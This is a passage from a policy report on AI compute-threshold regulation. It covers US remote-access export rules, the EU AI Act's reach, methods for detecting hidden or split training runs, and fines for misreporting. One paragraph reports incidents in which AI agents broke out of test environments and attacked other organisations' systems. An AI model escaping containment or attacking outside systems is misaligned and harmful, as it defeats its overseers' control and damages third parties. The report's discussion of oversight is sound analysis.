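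A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting chips through a foreign subsidiary, or by having a Singapore company rent them and train the model on its behalf. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts renting to Chinese companies after it has received the chips. If a data centre won't tell a supplier who its customers are, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt.

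Data centres that already provided computing above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. In December, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) still described the rule as interim, and the Bureau is taking comments until January.

Chinese companies had expected tighter controls, and The Business Times reports that some contacted data-centre operators earlier in November to reserve capacity. Developers did not similarly rush to release models before the AI Act's cut-off in August 2025, probably because losing access to chips would hurt them much more than extra paperwork.

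The effect on suppliers was quick. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* says that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The new rule separately requires licences for advanced chips sent to those four countries and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to rent advanced chips to ByteDance, stood to lose about $500 million in bank credit and perhaps the ByteDance deal.

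The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had told companies for years that renting out computing wasn't an export, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A company challenging the rule could cite both facts. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* also notes that the rule leaves a gap, because Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States, where no export takes place.

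### Four jurisdictional hooks

A jurisdictional hook is the fact that brings a developer under a government's rule. Each leaves a different way out.

| Hook | Example | What moving the training achieves | Remaining way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the machines are | Shipping limits on chips | Escapes the rule | None needed |
| Where the developer or its parent is based | US limits on sales to Chinese-owned companies | Nothing | Move the headquarters or sell the company |
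| Where the model is sold | EU AI Act | Nothing | Stay out of the market |
| Who supplies the chips or cloud service | US rule of November 2026 | Nothing, if the new site uses the same supplier | Find another supplier |

A compute threshold would be easiest to avoid if it applied only to training inside a country's borders. If the EU regulated training runs of more than 10^25 FLOP only when they took place in Europe, a developer could rent chips in Malaysia and sell the finished model in Paris. The EU would lose the data centre's business without keeping the model out of its market.

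Rules based on the developer's nationality are harder to avoid. For example, the US Treasury has limited investment in Chinese technology since January 2025. Its rule bars Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems with more than 10^25 operations, wherever those companies train them. The rule doesn't cover foreign developers with no link to the countries it names, however large their models.

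A rule that works through suppliers can reach nearly every developer, as long as there are few suppliers. CNA reports that leading Chinese labs still depend heavily on Nvidia's chips for their most demanding training. DeepSeek is working with Huawei on an alternative, and each developer that switches weakens American control. Such a rule also relies on the suppliers, which would rather make the sale. They would have to ask their customers' customers what they are training, and cloud records would be part of the evidence.

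The November rule applies only when the chips are subject to US rules and the company using them is from a restricted country. It does not cover a French developer renting 8,000 H100s in Norway or a Chinese developer using Huawei chips in Malaysia. These conditions suit a policy aimed at China but would be a poor basis for a general training threshold.

US state laws are less explicit about location. California's SB 53 doesn't specify where a frontier developer must be based or train its models to be covered. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a developer could have avoided it only by keeping both its development work and the model out of New York.

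### How EU rules reach foreign models

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A developer that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in Malaysia and sold it in the EU would have the same duties as one that trained in France. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there, according to the European Commission's guidelines.

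A provider can't avoid the EU's rules by keeping its model on a foreign server. Giving people in the EU access over the internet counts as placing the model on the market there, as does putting it in a chatbot or phone app they can use. Even internal use can count, if the provider needs the model to supply a product or service to others or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU.

A model can also reach the EU market inside another company's product. Suppose a developer in Singapore licenses its model to a software company in Canada, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in Germany. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the program does, and the developer is the provider even though it has never dealt with a European customer.

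The developer can avoid this only by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion must cover the use of its model in products meant for the EU. If it does this and the Canadian company sells the program in Germany anyway, the Canadian company becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties for a model it didn't train, including the systemic-risk duties if the model was over the threshold. The Canadian company would probably choose a different model instead, so a developer that excludes the EU should expect to lose some customers outside the EU too.

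### Models withheld from the EU

Developers that won't accept the EU's duties can stay out of the EU market. If a fifth of a model's income would come from the EU, the developer of a model that earns $50 million a month would lose $120 million a year, which is a lot to give up to avoid testing and reporting. If the model earns $2 million a month, the developer would lose $4.8 million a year, and the duties could plausibly cost that much. A developer that gives its model away may have even less to lose.

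Meta is the best-known example of a developer withholding models from the EU. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which can read images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its dispute was mainly with data protection authorities over training on Europeans' posts. That September, Meta released the Llama 3.2 image models under a licence that withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU.

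The compute threshold doesn't explain this decision. The larger of those models was built on Llama 3.1 70B, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the image training probably didn't push the total over the 10^25 threshold. Meta also released Llama 3.1 405B in the EU, although its training compute was nearly four times the threshold. If Meta had wanted to avoid the systemic-risk duties, it would have withheld the 405B model.

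Meta's licence still let people in the EU use products containing the models, so an American company could build one into an app and sell it there. It is hard to call that a clear exclusion under the later guidelines, and Meta might still be the provider. Tencent released Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 under a stricter licence that doesn't apply in the EU at all. That model has 52 billion active parameters and was trained on 7 trillion tokens, so its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, which is also well below the threshold.

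Other models were only delayed in the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, about four months after its first release, following questions from the Irish data protection authority. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the EU in February 2025, 12 weeks after the American launch. Both delays ended before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

### Whether a compute threshold has moved any training

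There is no well-documented case of a developer moving its training because of a compute threshold. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models abroad to get access to chips. OpenAI has announced data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, but cheap power, local investors and the need for more capacity are enough to explain those plans. Training in either place wouldn't exempt OpenAI from the AI Act as long as it sold its models in the EU.

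The closest example is Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, which moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, after the US Treasury had asked about an American venture firm's investment in it. The Treasury's rules include the 10^25 threshold, but Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so its own training compute was probably irrelevant. The move also made it easier to deal with American suppliers and investors.

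No developer is known to have trained a model abroad to avoid a compute threshold, but this is only weak evidence that none has, because developers don't have to announce why they chose a site. There is more reason to doubt it because moving wouldn't work against the main threshold now in force, which triggers the EU's systemic-risk duties. A developer that moved would still have those duties unless it also stopped selling the model in Europe, and if it did that, it wouldn't need to move.

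## Detecting split or unreported training runs

A regulator enforcing a compute threshold has to check the figures that developers declare and find training runs that nobody has declared. Checking declared figures is easier, because the developer has already named the model and supplied a number. To find an undeclared run, the regulator has to look at the machines, and the companies that own them hold most of the evidence.

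### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues describe four checks: comparing two estimates of the same training run, working backwards from its energy use, asking the cloud company, and judging from the finished model's performance. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example shows what each check could achieve near the EU threshold. Training it took 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP by the Commission's count. Suppose its developer declares 9.0 × 10^24. The true figure is then 1.27 times the declared one.

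The simplest check is to ask developers for both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate of training compute. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between the two as evidence of non-compliance. But honest estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average and can differ by up to a factor of two. If one of a developer's estimates were correct and the other were off by a factor of nine, the gap would still fall below the tenfold threshold.

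A tenfold limit on the gap between the two estimates is also very lenient. Estimates of 9 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 would pass, although they put the model on opposite sides of the threshold. A regulator would do better to ask for a detailed explanation, including the inputs to both calculations, whenever one estimate is more than twice the other. Even then, the developer supplies both estimates, so comparing them can reveal careless errors but not false figures that have been made to agree.

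Energy use gives the regulator a third figure. The AI Act requires a model's technical documentation to include its known or estimated energy consumption. Suppose the developer used 11.2 million kilowatt-hours, and each H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts:

11.2 million ÷ 1.4 = 8 million chip-hours

Eight million chip-hours yield the true figure of 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation and the declared figure at 32%, which is well within the normal range of 20% to 60%. The regulator therefore can't tell from the energy record which figure is correct unless it also knows the utilisation.

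A cloud company can independently confirm the chip-hours because it bills for them. But its records give only an upper limit on training compute, since the customer may have used some of the time for experiments or for running finished models. If the bill shows 10 million chip-hours, the declared training compute would account for 6.3 million at 40% utilisation, and the regulator would have to find out how the developer used the rest.

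The remaining check is to infer a model's compute from its test scores, as Epoch AI does when a developer publishes few details. This needs no confidential information, and Erben and colleagues suggest it for spot checks on models whose developers declare figures clearly below the threshold. But Epoch AI's estimates of this kind were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and a model may score higher than its declared compute would predict because its developer found a better method. If the regulator calibrated the test on models from a year earlier, progress in methods alone could make the estimate 1.8 to 5.3 times too high.

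All four checks have errors larger than the factor of 1.27 they would need to detect, so none could show that this developer was over the threshold. They would be much more useful against a developer that had used 10^26 FLOP and declared the same 9.0 × 10^24.

### Better records

A regulator could narrow these errors by getting the developer's plans before training starts. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers notify the Commission when they commit their computing resources, usually in the last two weeks before pre-training. By then a provider knows how many chips each stage will use, what utilisation to expect and how long training should take. The regulator could later compare the declared total with the plan. This wouldn't help with the developer in the example if it never expected to cross the threshold, because it would have had no reason to notify.

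Companies could also log all their computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a database with an entry for every job, showing who ran it, on which chips, for how long and with what data. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen argue that with extra safeguards the error could be as low as about 6%, even if people in the company tried to defeat the audit.

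An audit with a 6% error could distinguish 9.0 × 10^24 from 1.14 × 10^25. But Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to show how a company divides its computing between research and other work, and the 6% is their own estimate of what a future audit could achieve. To check a threshold, the auditor would also have to assign each job to a particular model, which would raise the disputes over synthetic data and failed experiments.

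### Finding a run that nobody declared

Under the AI Act, the Commission usually learns that an undeclared model exists when its developer starts selling it, and then only the model's compute is in doubt. Detection is harder for models that developers keep for internal use, and for models covered by the US state laws, which can impose duties from the start of training.

Few companies have enough chips to train a model above the threshold, so a regulator can begin by identifying those companies. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large computing clusters and their owners from public statements, mandatory reports and chip sales. Meta, for example, announced publicly that it was buying 350,000 H100 chips. Regulators could also use satellite images and electricity data to look for undeclared clusters, though Erben and colleagues would keep this as a last resort against companies suspected of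 persistent false reporting.

Cloud companies could supply what a map of clusters doesn't show, which is who is renting them, under a know-your-customer rule like the one the US government proposed in 2024 but never finished. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests borrowing from the rules for banks. A cloud company would identify each large customer, ask what the computing was for and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would also watch for unexpected increases in use and for signs that a customer was training a model.

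Each cloud company would still see only its own share of a customer's work. A customer could divide or disguise its computing so that no part appears to cross a threshold. Researchers call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports to the authorities.

### Adding up a customer's jobs

The most detailed proposal for detecting compute structuring comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Their method has cloud companies report large jobs, and then adds together those that could belong to the same training run. It rests on five assumptions:

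- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run the training of a frontier model.
- They can record each job's hardware, duration, data traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code or data.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The cloud company first sorts its jobs. If the customer says a job is training, the company accepts that. Otherwise, it compares the job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines with set limits. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as "potentially training". The company can ignore the rest.

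The reporting limit on total operations is far below the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24, because several smaller jobs may add up to one large run. Twenty jobs of 6 × 10^24 operations each would total 1.2 × 10^26, and each job would be six times the reporting limit.

The next step is to add up the compute from each customer's reported jobs, for every period between its earliest job and its latest. The method combines jobs that ran one after another, since each could have continued training the same model. It also combines jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data, because the parts of a training run have to share their results. If a combined total exceeds the legal threshold, or the jobs together run fast enough to be a concern, the customer is due for an inspection.

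Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that a developer staying under it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. Their aim is to delay such a developer until its model is out of date. For a threshold of 10^26 operations and a period of three years, the limit is:

10^26 ÷ (94.6 million seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

About 1,070 H100s can reach that at peak speed. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, the figure would be about 107.

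Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job wouldn't defeat the method, because a customer can add misleading activity but can't reduce the operations that training requires. This is a good argument about total operations, but it doesn't help the cloud company tell training from other work that is just as large.

Seferis and Fist worked out the method by reasoning and have not tested it on real workloads. They acknowledge that the job data published by cloud companies doesn't represent frontier training. They claim in their title only that detection is "likely feasible", and even that depends on the five assumptions.

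The assumption about the number of cloud companies looks doubtful for the EU threshold. The Indonesian telecoms company that INF Tech used had about 2,300 Blackwell chips, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks at 40% utilisation. Seferis and Fist say the precise number of providers isn't important, but the totals will omit jobs run on any provider that doesn't report. The method adds up jobs by customer, so it also needs ownership records to recognise two affiliates as one group.

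Shared reporting is the main thing missing. Cloud companies already collect most of the technical data and know whom they are billing, but Seferis and Fist accept that getting the United States, the EU and China to cooperate would be a political problem. They hope cloud companies might start sharing the data voluntarily.

### False alarms

Seferis and Fist would rather have unnecessary inspections than miss a training run. They think the extra inspections are acceptable because so few companies can afford frontier training.

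But a popular chatbot also needs a lot of computing power. At peak speed, a service running on 10,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in 28 hours and 10^26 in about 117 days. Every large AI service would therefore count as "potentially training" all the time, and its total would eventually pass the legal threshold even if its owner never trained anything. Large weather or physics simulations could also be flagged. With the lower limits needed for the EU threshold, the method would cover many more customers, including some with only about a hundred chips.

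Inspectors would need a quick way to distinguish training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to do this using readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded about 117 chip-hours of work on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to the newest data-centre chips, and trained a program to recognise training jobs. The program was right 98.2% of the time on undisguised work, with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

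At that rate, a cloud company that ran 1,000 large non-training jobs would wrongly flag about 31 of them, which seems manageable. The program did worse on work designed to fool it, and its accuracy on the hardest unfamiliar cases ranged from 43% to 87%. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, so the results may not hold for clusters of thousands. They point out that Seferis and Fist's method would fail if customers could reliably disguise training from their cloud company.

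### Developers that own their data centres

Seferis and Fist's proposal helps little when developers train models in their own data centres, as Google and Meta do, because a report from the owner is then no more independent than a report from the developer. Regulators can usually find a large data centre because its size and power consumption are hard to hide, but they can't see from outside what its chips are calculating.

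One option is to measure the power supply. The chips in a large training run work in step, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that detects this rhythm in a whole facility's electricity use. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in a facility that was supposed to be running finished models, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best disguise tested hid most runs from a five-minute reading, but the meter could still detect at least 87% over a full day. In small-scale training, this disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result.

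Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a sensor around the power cable to measure the current drawn by real chips. A program trained on a recording of permitted work raised an alarm when the current no longer matched the patterns it had learned. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 8,000 chips had its own sensor and behaved the same way, inspectors would get about 22,000 false alarms a day. The system is also only as reliable as the recording, which the operator supplies.

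*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a coded fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the jobs it declared could have produced that traffic. The proposal doesn't cover chips in a building the regulator doesn't know about.

A regulator could use these methods to detect training, but not to measure how much compute went into a particular model. Detecting training at Google or Meta would add little, because nobody disputes that they do it. The methods suit an agreement that bans training on certain machines better than a threshold that allows training of any size as long as the developer reports it.

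### Training spread over many sites

Detection is easiest when a training run uses one large cluster with very fast connections. Researchers are finding ways to train across several sites with much less communication, and companies have commercial reasons to use them, such as a shortage of electricity at any one site. As these methods improve, a run may not need any single cluster large enough to attract attention, and data traffic will be weaker evidence that separate jobs are part of the same run.

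Seferis and Fist identified this as the one case in which their method fails. They thought that frontier-scale training would still produce enough traffic to detect even if communication were cut a thousandfold, and that experiments so far had been too small to show whether distributed training would work at that scale. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the field, warns that regulators could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It also cites a more basic objection from a critic, Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over the whole infrastructure.

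In autumn 2024, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, wrote *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He thought thresholds were a reasonable way to identify the models that the four largest AI companies would train over the next couple of years, but that lasting rules would need a different basis. He expected distributed training to weaken know-your-customer rules in particular, because customers who know the published limit for each data centre can stay below it.

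Ball didn't expect leading companies to hide their training this way, and he wasn't sure that distributed training would ever work well enough. His objection is strongest against rules that look at each data centre separately. A rule that added up a customer's computing across all data centres, as Seferis and Fist's proposal aims to do, would be harder to avoid, but it would need shared reporting that doesn't yet exist.

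In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Rahman (2026) agrees that distributed training leaves a serious gap but thinks regulators can make it much harder to exploit. The table gives his ratings of how well the four measures he recommends would work. These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried the measures against hidden training.

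| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and when ownership changes. Distributed training is less efficient, so it needs more chips, and a registry would make those chips harder to acquire unnoticed. Chips could also answer signals from servers at known locations, which would show roughly where the chips are. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. Existing chips can't do this without suitable firmware, and many will stay in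 use for years.

The usual definition of a registrable cluster considers only speed. Rahman estimates that registering clusters by memory as well would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10^25 FLOP by about half, assuming strict limits on unregistered clusters. The developer would also need far more sites, and so more staff who might report what they knew.

Large purchases leave financial records too. Rahman suggests that regulators audit organisations they suspect of buying undisclosed computing equipment, much as banks and governments look for money laundering. This seems one of the more practical ideas because it relies on existing invoices and bank transfers. He advises against limiting internet speeds, which would burden everyone, and against monitoring internet traffic, because most of it is encrypted.

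### What regulators can do today

The European Commission has the clearest powers to check a declared figure. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand documents and information from the provider, which is enough to compare estimates and check energy use. It can also test any model on public sale.

The Commission has no system for collecting training records from cloud companies. Erben and colleagues think such a system would be technically feasible but legally difficult, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The Commission would have to enforce EU law abroad or get help from other governments, above all the United States.

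The US government came closer to such a system under the Biden order, since revoked, which required companies to report large computing clusters. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made data centres identify customers with enough computing power to train a regulated model. SB 53, the law that replaced it, has no such rule. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as relying on companies to disclose their practices and on government to verify what they say, and urges California to build up its capacity for assessment.

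The US export rule of November 2026 is the closest rule in force to Seferis and Fist's proposal. It adds up computing power across linked data centres and, as Jones Day notes, requires suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers. But it does not count the operations used to train a model, and it applies only to customers from restricted countries. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the rule a major step but said it was "all going to come down to enforcement".

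Chip location checks aren't yet compulsory. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee approved a bill in 2026 to require them for exported chips, and that senators added a version to their annual defence bill. The checks are meant to stop smuggling, so the requirement wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States.

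### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Cloud customers have good reasons to object to monitoring. A company's computing bill can reveal when its next model is due and how large it will be. The biggest cloud companies also develop AI themselves or invest in developers, so sharing records among them could give that information to a customer's competitors. Reporting to a regulator would be safer than sharing records directly, which Seferis and Fist also allow.

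Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' names with identifiers and leaving code and data out of the reports. That protects the content of the work but wouldn't do much to conceal the customer. If only a few companies can afford 50,000 chips, anyone in the industry could probably guess which company a report described.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) would limit the burden by applying the rules only to frontier-scale computing, which involves few companies. This works better at 10^26 operations than at 10^25, and it conflicts with the need for reports on much smaller jobs. A regulator that follows Seferis and Fist in setting the reporting limit at a hundredth of the threshold would have to monitor many companies that will never train a regulated model.

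Power and temperature readings are less intrusive than access to a company's software, but they can still reveal details of what a chip is running. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. A regulator that installed such sensors would need strict rules on how much detail to record and how long to keep the data.

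Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud companies to release records as proof of compliance. This avoids the legal problem of demanding records from abroad and lets the developer decide what to disclose. It would suit a developer whose honest estimate is close to the threshold and who wants to remove doubt, but a developer that had never declared its training run would have no reason to take part.

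## Penalties for hiding or misreporting training compute

Regulators can check only some of what developers declare, so they depend partly on developers' fear of being caught. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can take a model off the market. Penalties under US state laws are much smaller, and those laws don't directly address false compute figures.

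### When a provider has to notify

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the 10^25 threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. Providers usually know before the model crosses the threshold. The Act's recitals point out that developers allocate their chips before training starts, so they can work out the total in advance. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate a model's cumulative compute before the main pre-training run.

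The developer that planned to train its 70-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens would use 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. On its 8,000 chips, the run would take about 38 days and would cross the threshold on day 37. But the developer knows the planned total before day 1, so it has to notify by day 14 at the latest. If it waited until two weeks after the crossing, it would be more than five weeks late.

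A provider that estimates it will stay below the threshold must track the compute it has used and the compute it still expects to use. If it decides during training to add data, and the new total is over the threshold, the two weeks start from that decision.

The notification is short, with the compute to two significant figures and a description of how the provider estimated it. A provider can attach test results or forecasts to argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but it has the burden of proof. Promising to add safeguards isn't enough. If the Commission accepts the arguments and later learns that they rested on incomplete or misleading information, it can reverse its decision.

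### What silence or a false figure can lead to

If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative. The extra duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, however long the Commission took to find out. A provider whose model crossed the threshold in March 2027 and who was caught a year later would have failed to notify the Commission and missed a year of those duties.

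*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the Act's rules. Ignoring a request for information, or giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer, is a separate ground for a fine. A provider that hid a model and then lied about it would commit two infringements, but the article doesn't specify whether the 3% limit applies to each or to both together. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the amount.

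The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the parameters, the source code and the machines that host the model, including everything the provider's own employees can reach. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. This access helps the Commission measure what a model can do, but a finished model doesn't contain a record of its training compute, so the Commission has to request documents to find that out.

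The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, but only if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. A wrong compute figure wouldn't meet that test on its own.

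Waiting for the time limit on fines to pass is a poor strategy for a provider that hides its training compute. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for continuing conduct the five years start only when the conduct ends. A failure to notify probably continues until the provider notifies, so a provider that crossed the threshold in 2027 but did not notify until 2030 could still face a fine in 2035. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

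### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission gained the power to fine them, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents providers and is more likely to know.)

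One set of requests covered safety, including outside testing and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. A provider that had hidden its model's compute would presumably not have received those extra questions.

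The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request about a model. According to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer simple requests about AI systems, meaning the products built on models.

The Commission then turned to a series of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models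 that escape while their developers are still testing them.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which ones happened in Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said formal investigations were possible.

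By early December there was no public sign of formal proceedings or a fine against any model provider. The public accounts also don't mention any request about how a provider counted its compute. The incidents show that even well-known companies with a legal duty to report may leave the regulator with an incomplete record, and a training run is easier to hide than an attack on someone else's servers.

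### Penalties in the US states

California's SB 53 sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Under New York's RAISE Act, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have allowed up to $10 million and $30 million. Illinois, like the other two states, reserves its main civil penalties for large frontier developers.

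SB 53 doesn't require developers to file a compute figure with the state, so they have no such filing to falsify. It prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they follow their own risk framework. If a large developer secretly trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, its clearest violations would be its failures to publish required documents. A false public claim that the model took 9 × 10^25 might count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the Attorney General would have to prove the connection between the compute figure and that risk.

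The public can't sue under the California or New York law to enforce the developer's duties. In the EU, only the Commission can fine model providers, but companies that build products on a model can file a formal complaint against its provider. These companies may notice that a model performs surprisingly well for one supposedly trained with modest compute, though they are unlikely to know how much compute it took.

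### When a fine is large enough to deter

A simple calculation shows whom the EU's fines might deter. Let S be what a provider saves by hiding a model, F the fine, and p the probability that the Commission discovers the model and imposes the fine. A provider that cares only about money will hide the model if:

S > p × F

For illustration, suppose hiding the model saves €20 million and the Commission always imposes the maximum fine.

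| Annual worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Probability of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €15 million | No probability is enough |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 33% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 6.7% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | 1.3% |

Under these assumptions, the fine alone can't deter a company with turnover below about €667 million, because the company would save more than the fine even if it were sure to be punished. These smaller companies also have the most to gain from staying under the threshold.

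The maximum fine probably overstates what the company can expect to pay. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives some idea of how often the Commission imposes fines. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases since 2023 and fines of between €120 million and €550 million against three companies. If 3 in 20 discovered models led to the maximum fine, the Commission would have to discover 44% of hidden models to deter the company with €10 billion in turnover. If the fines were half the maximum, it would have to discover 89%. These figures are very rough, because some of the platform cases are still open and it may be easier to prove that a declaration is false than that a platform is badly designed.

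A company's structure could also affect the maximum fine. Suppose the company with €10 billion in turnover is a group, and the provider is a separate subsidiary with no revenue. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover without mentioning its group. If only the subsidiary's turnover counted, the maximum fine would fall from €300 million to €15 million. The Commission would probably argue for using the whole group's turnover, as it does in competition cases. This question doesn't arise under the state laws, which expressly include affiliates.

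### Losses besides the fine

A provider that is caught still has to comply, so it loses part of what it saved. Suppose the company with €200 million in turnover has to spend €10 million of the €20 million it saved by not complying. If the Commission also withdraws the model for six months, and the company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, it loses another €20 million in sales. With the €15 million fine, the total is €45 million, and a 44% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. This overstates the loss somewhat, because the company would save some costs while the model was off the market. Withdrawal is also an extreme measure, and a small company could reasonably doubt that the Commission would use it over a model that had caused no harm.

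The financial cost of a damaged reputation is harder to estimate. Banks and governments that buy AI services may avoid a supplier that lied to its regulator. Investors may wonder what else the company has misreported, which would be particularly damaging if it were preparing to go public.

Article 101 allows fines against the provider, but not against an executive who approves a false compute figure. Executives could still be personally liable under other laws, such as US securities law if they mislead investors. Such a case would depend on what the company told investors, and a false compute figure would matter only if it was important to them.

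### An honest dispute and a lie

The same compute figure can be a defensible estimate or a lie, depending on whether the developer discloses what it left out. In the worked example from the section on counting, the total was 11.4 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's guidelines, but 9.2 × 10^24 without the private synthetic data. If a developer records the lower figure and explains to the AI Office that it left out the synthetic data because it reads the Act differently, the Commission can add the missing 2.2 × 10^24 and, if the developer still objects, let a court decide. If another developer records the same figure without mentioning the synthetic data, the Commission has no way of knowing there is anything to dispute.

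The words "intentionally or negligently" protect a provider that made a careful estimate within the 30% margin and never discovered its mistake. The Commission could hardly fine such a provider for missing a deadline it had no reason to know about.

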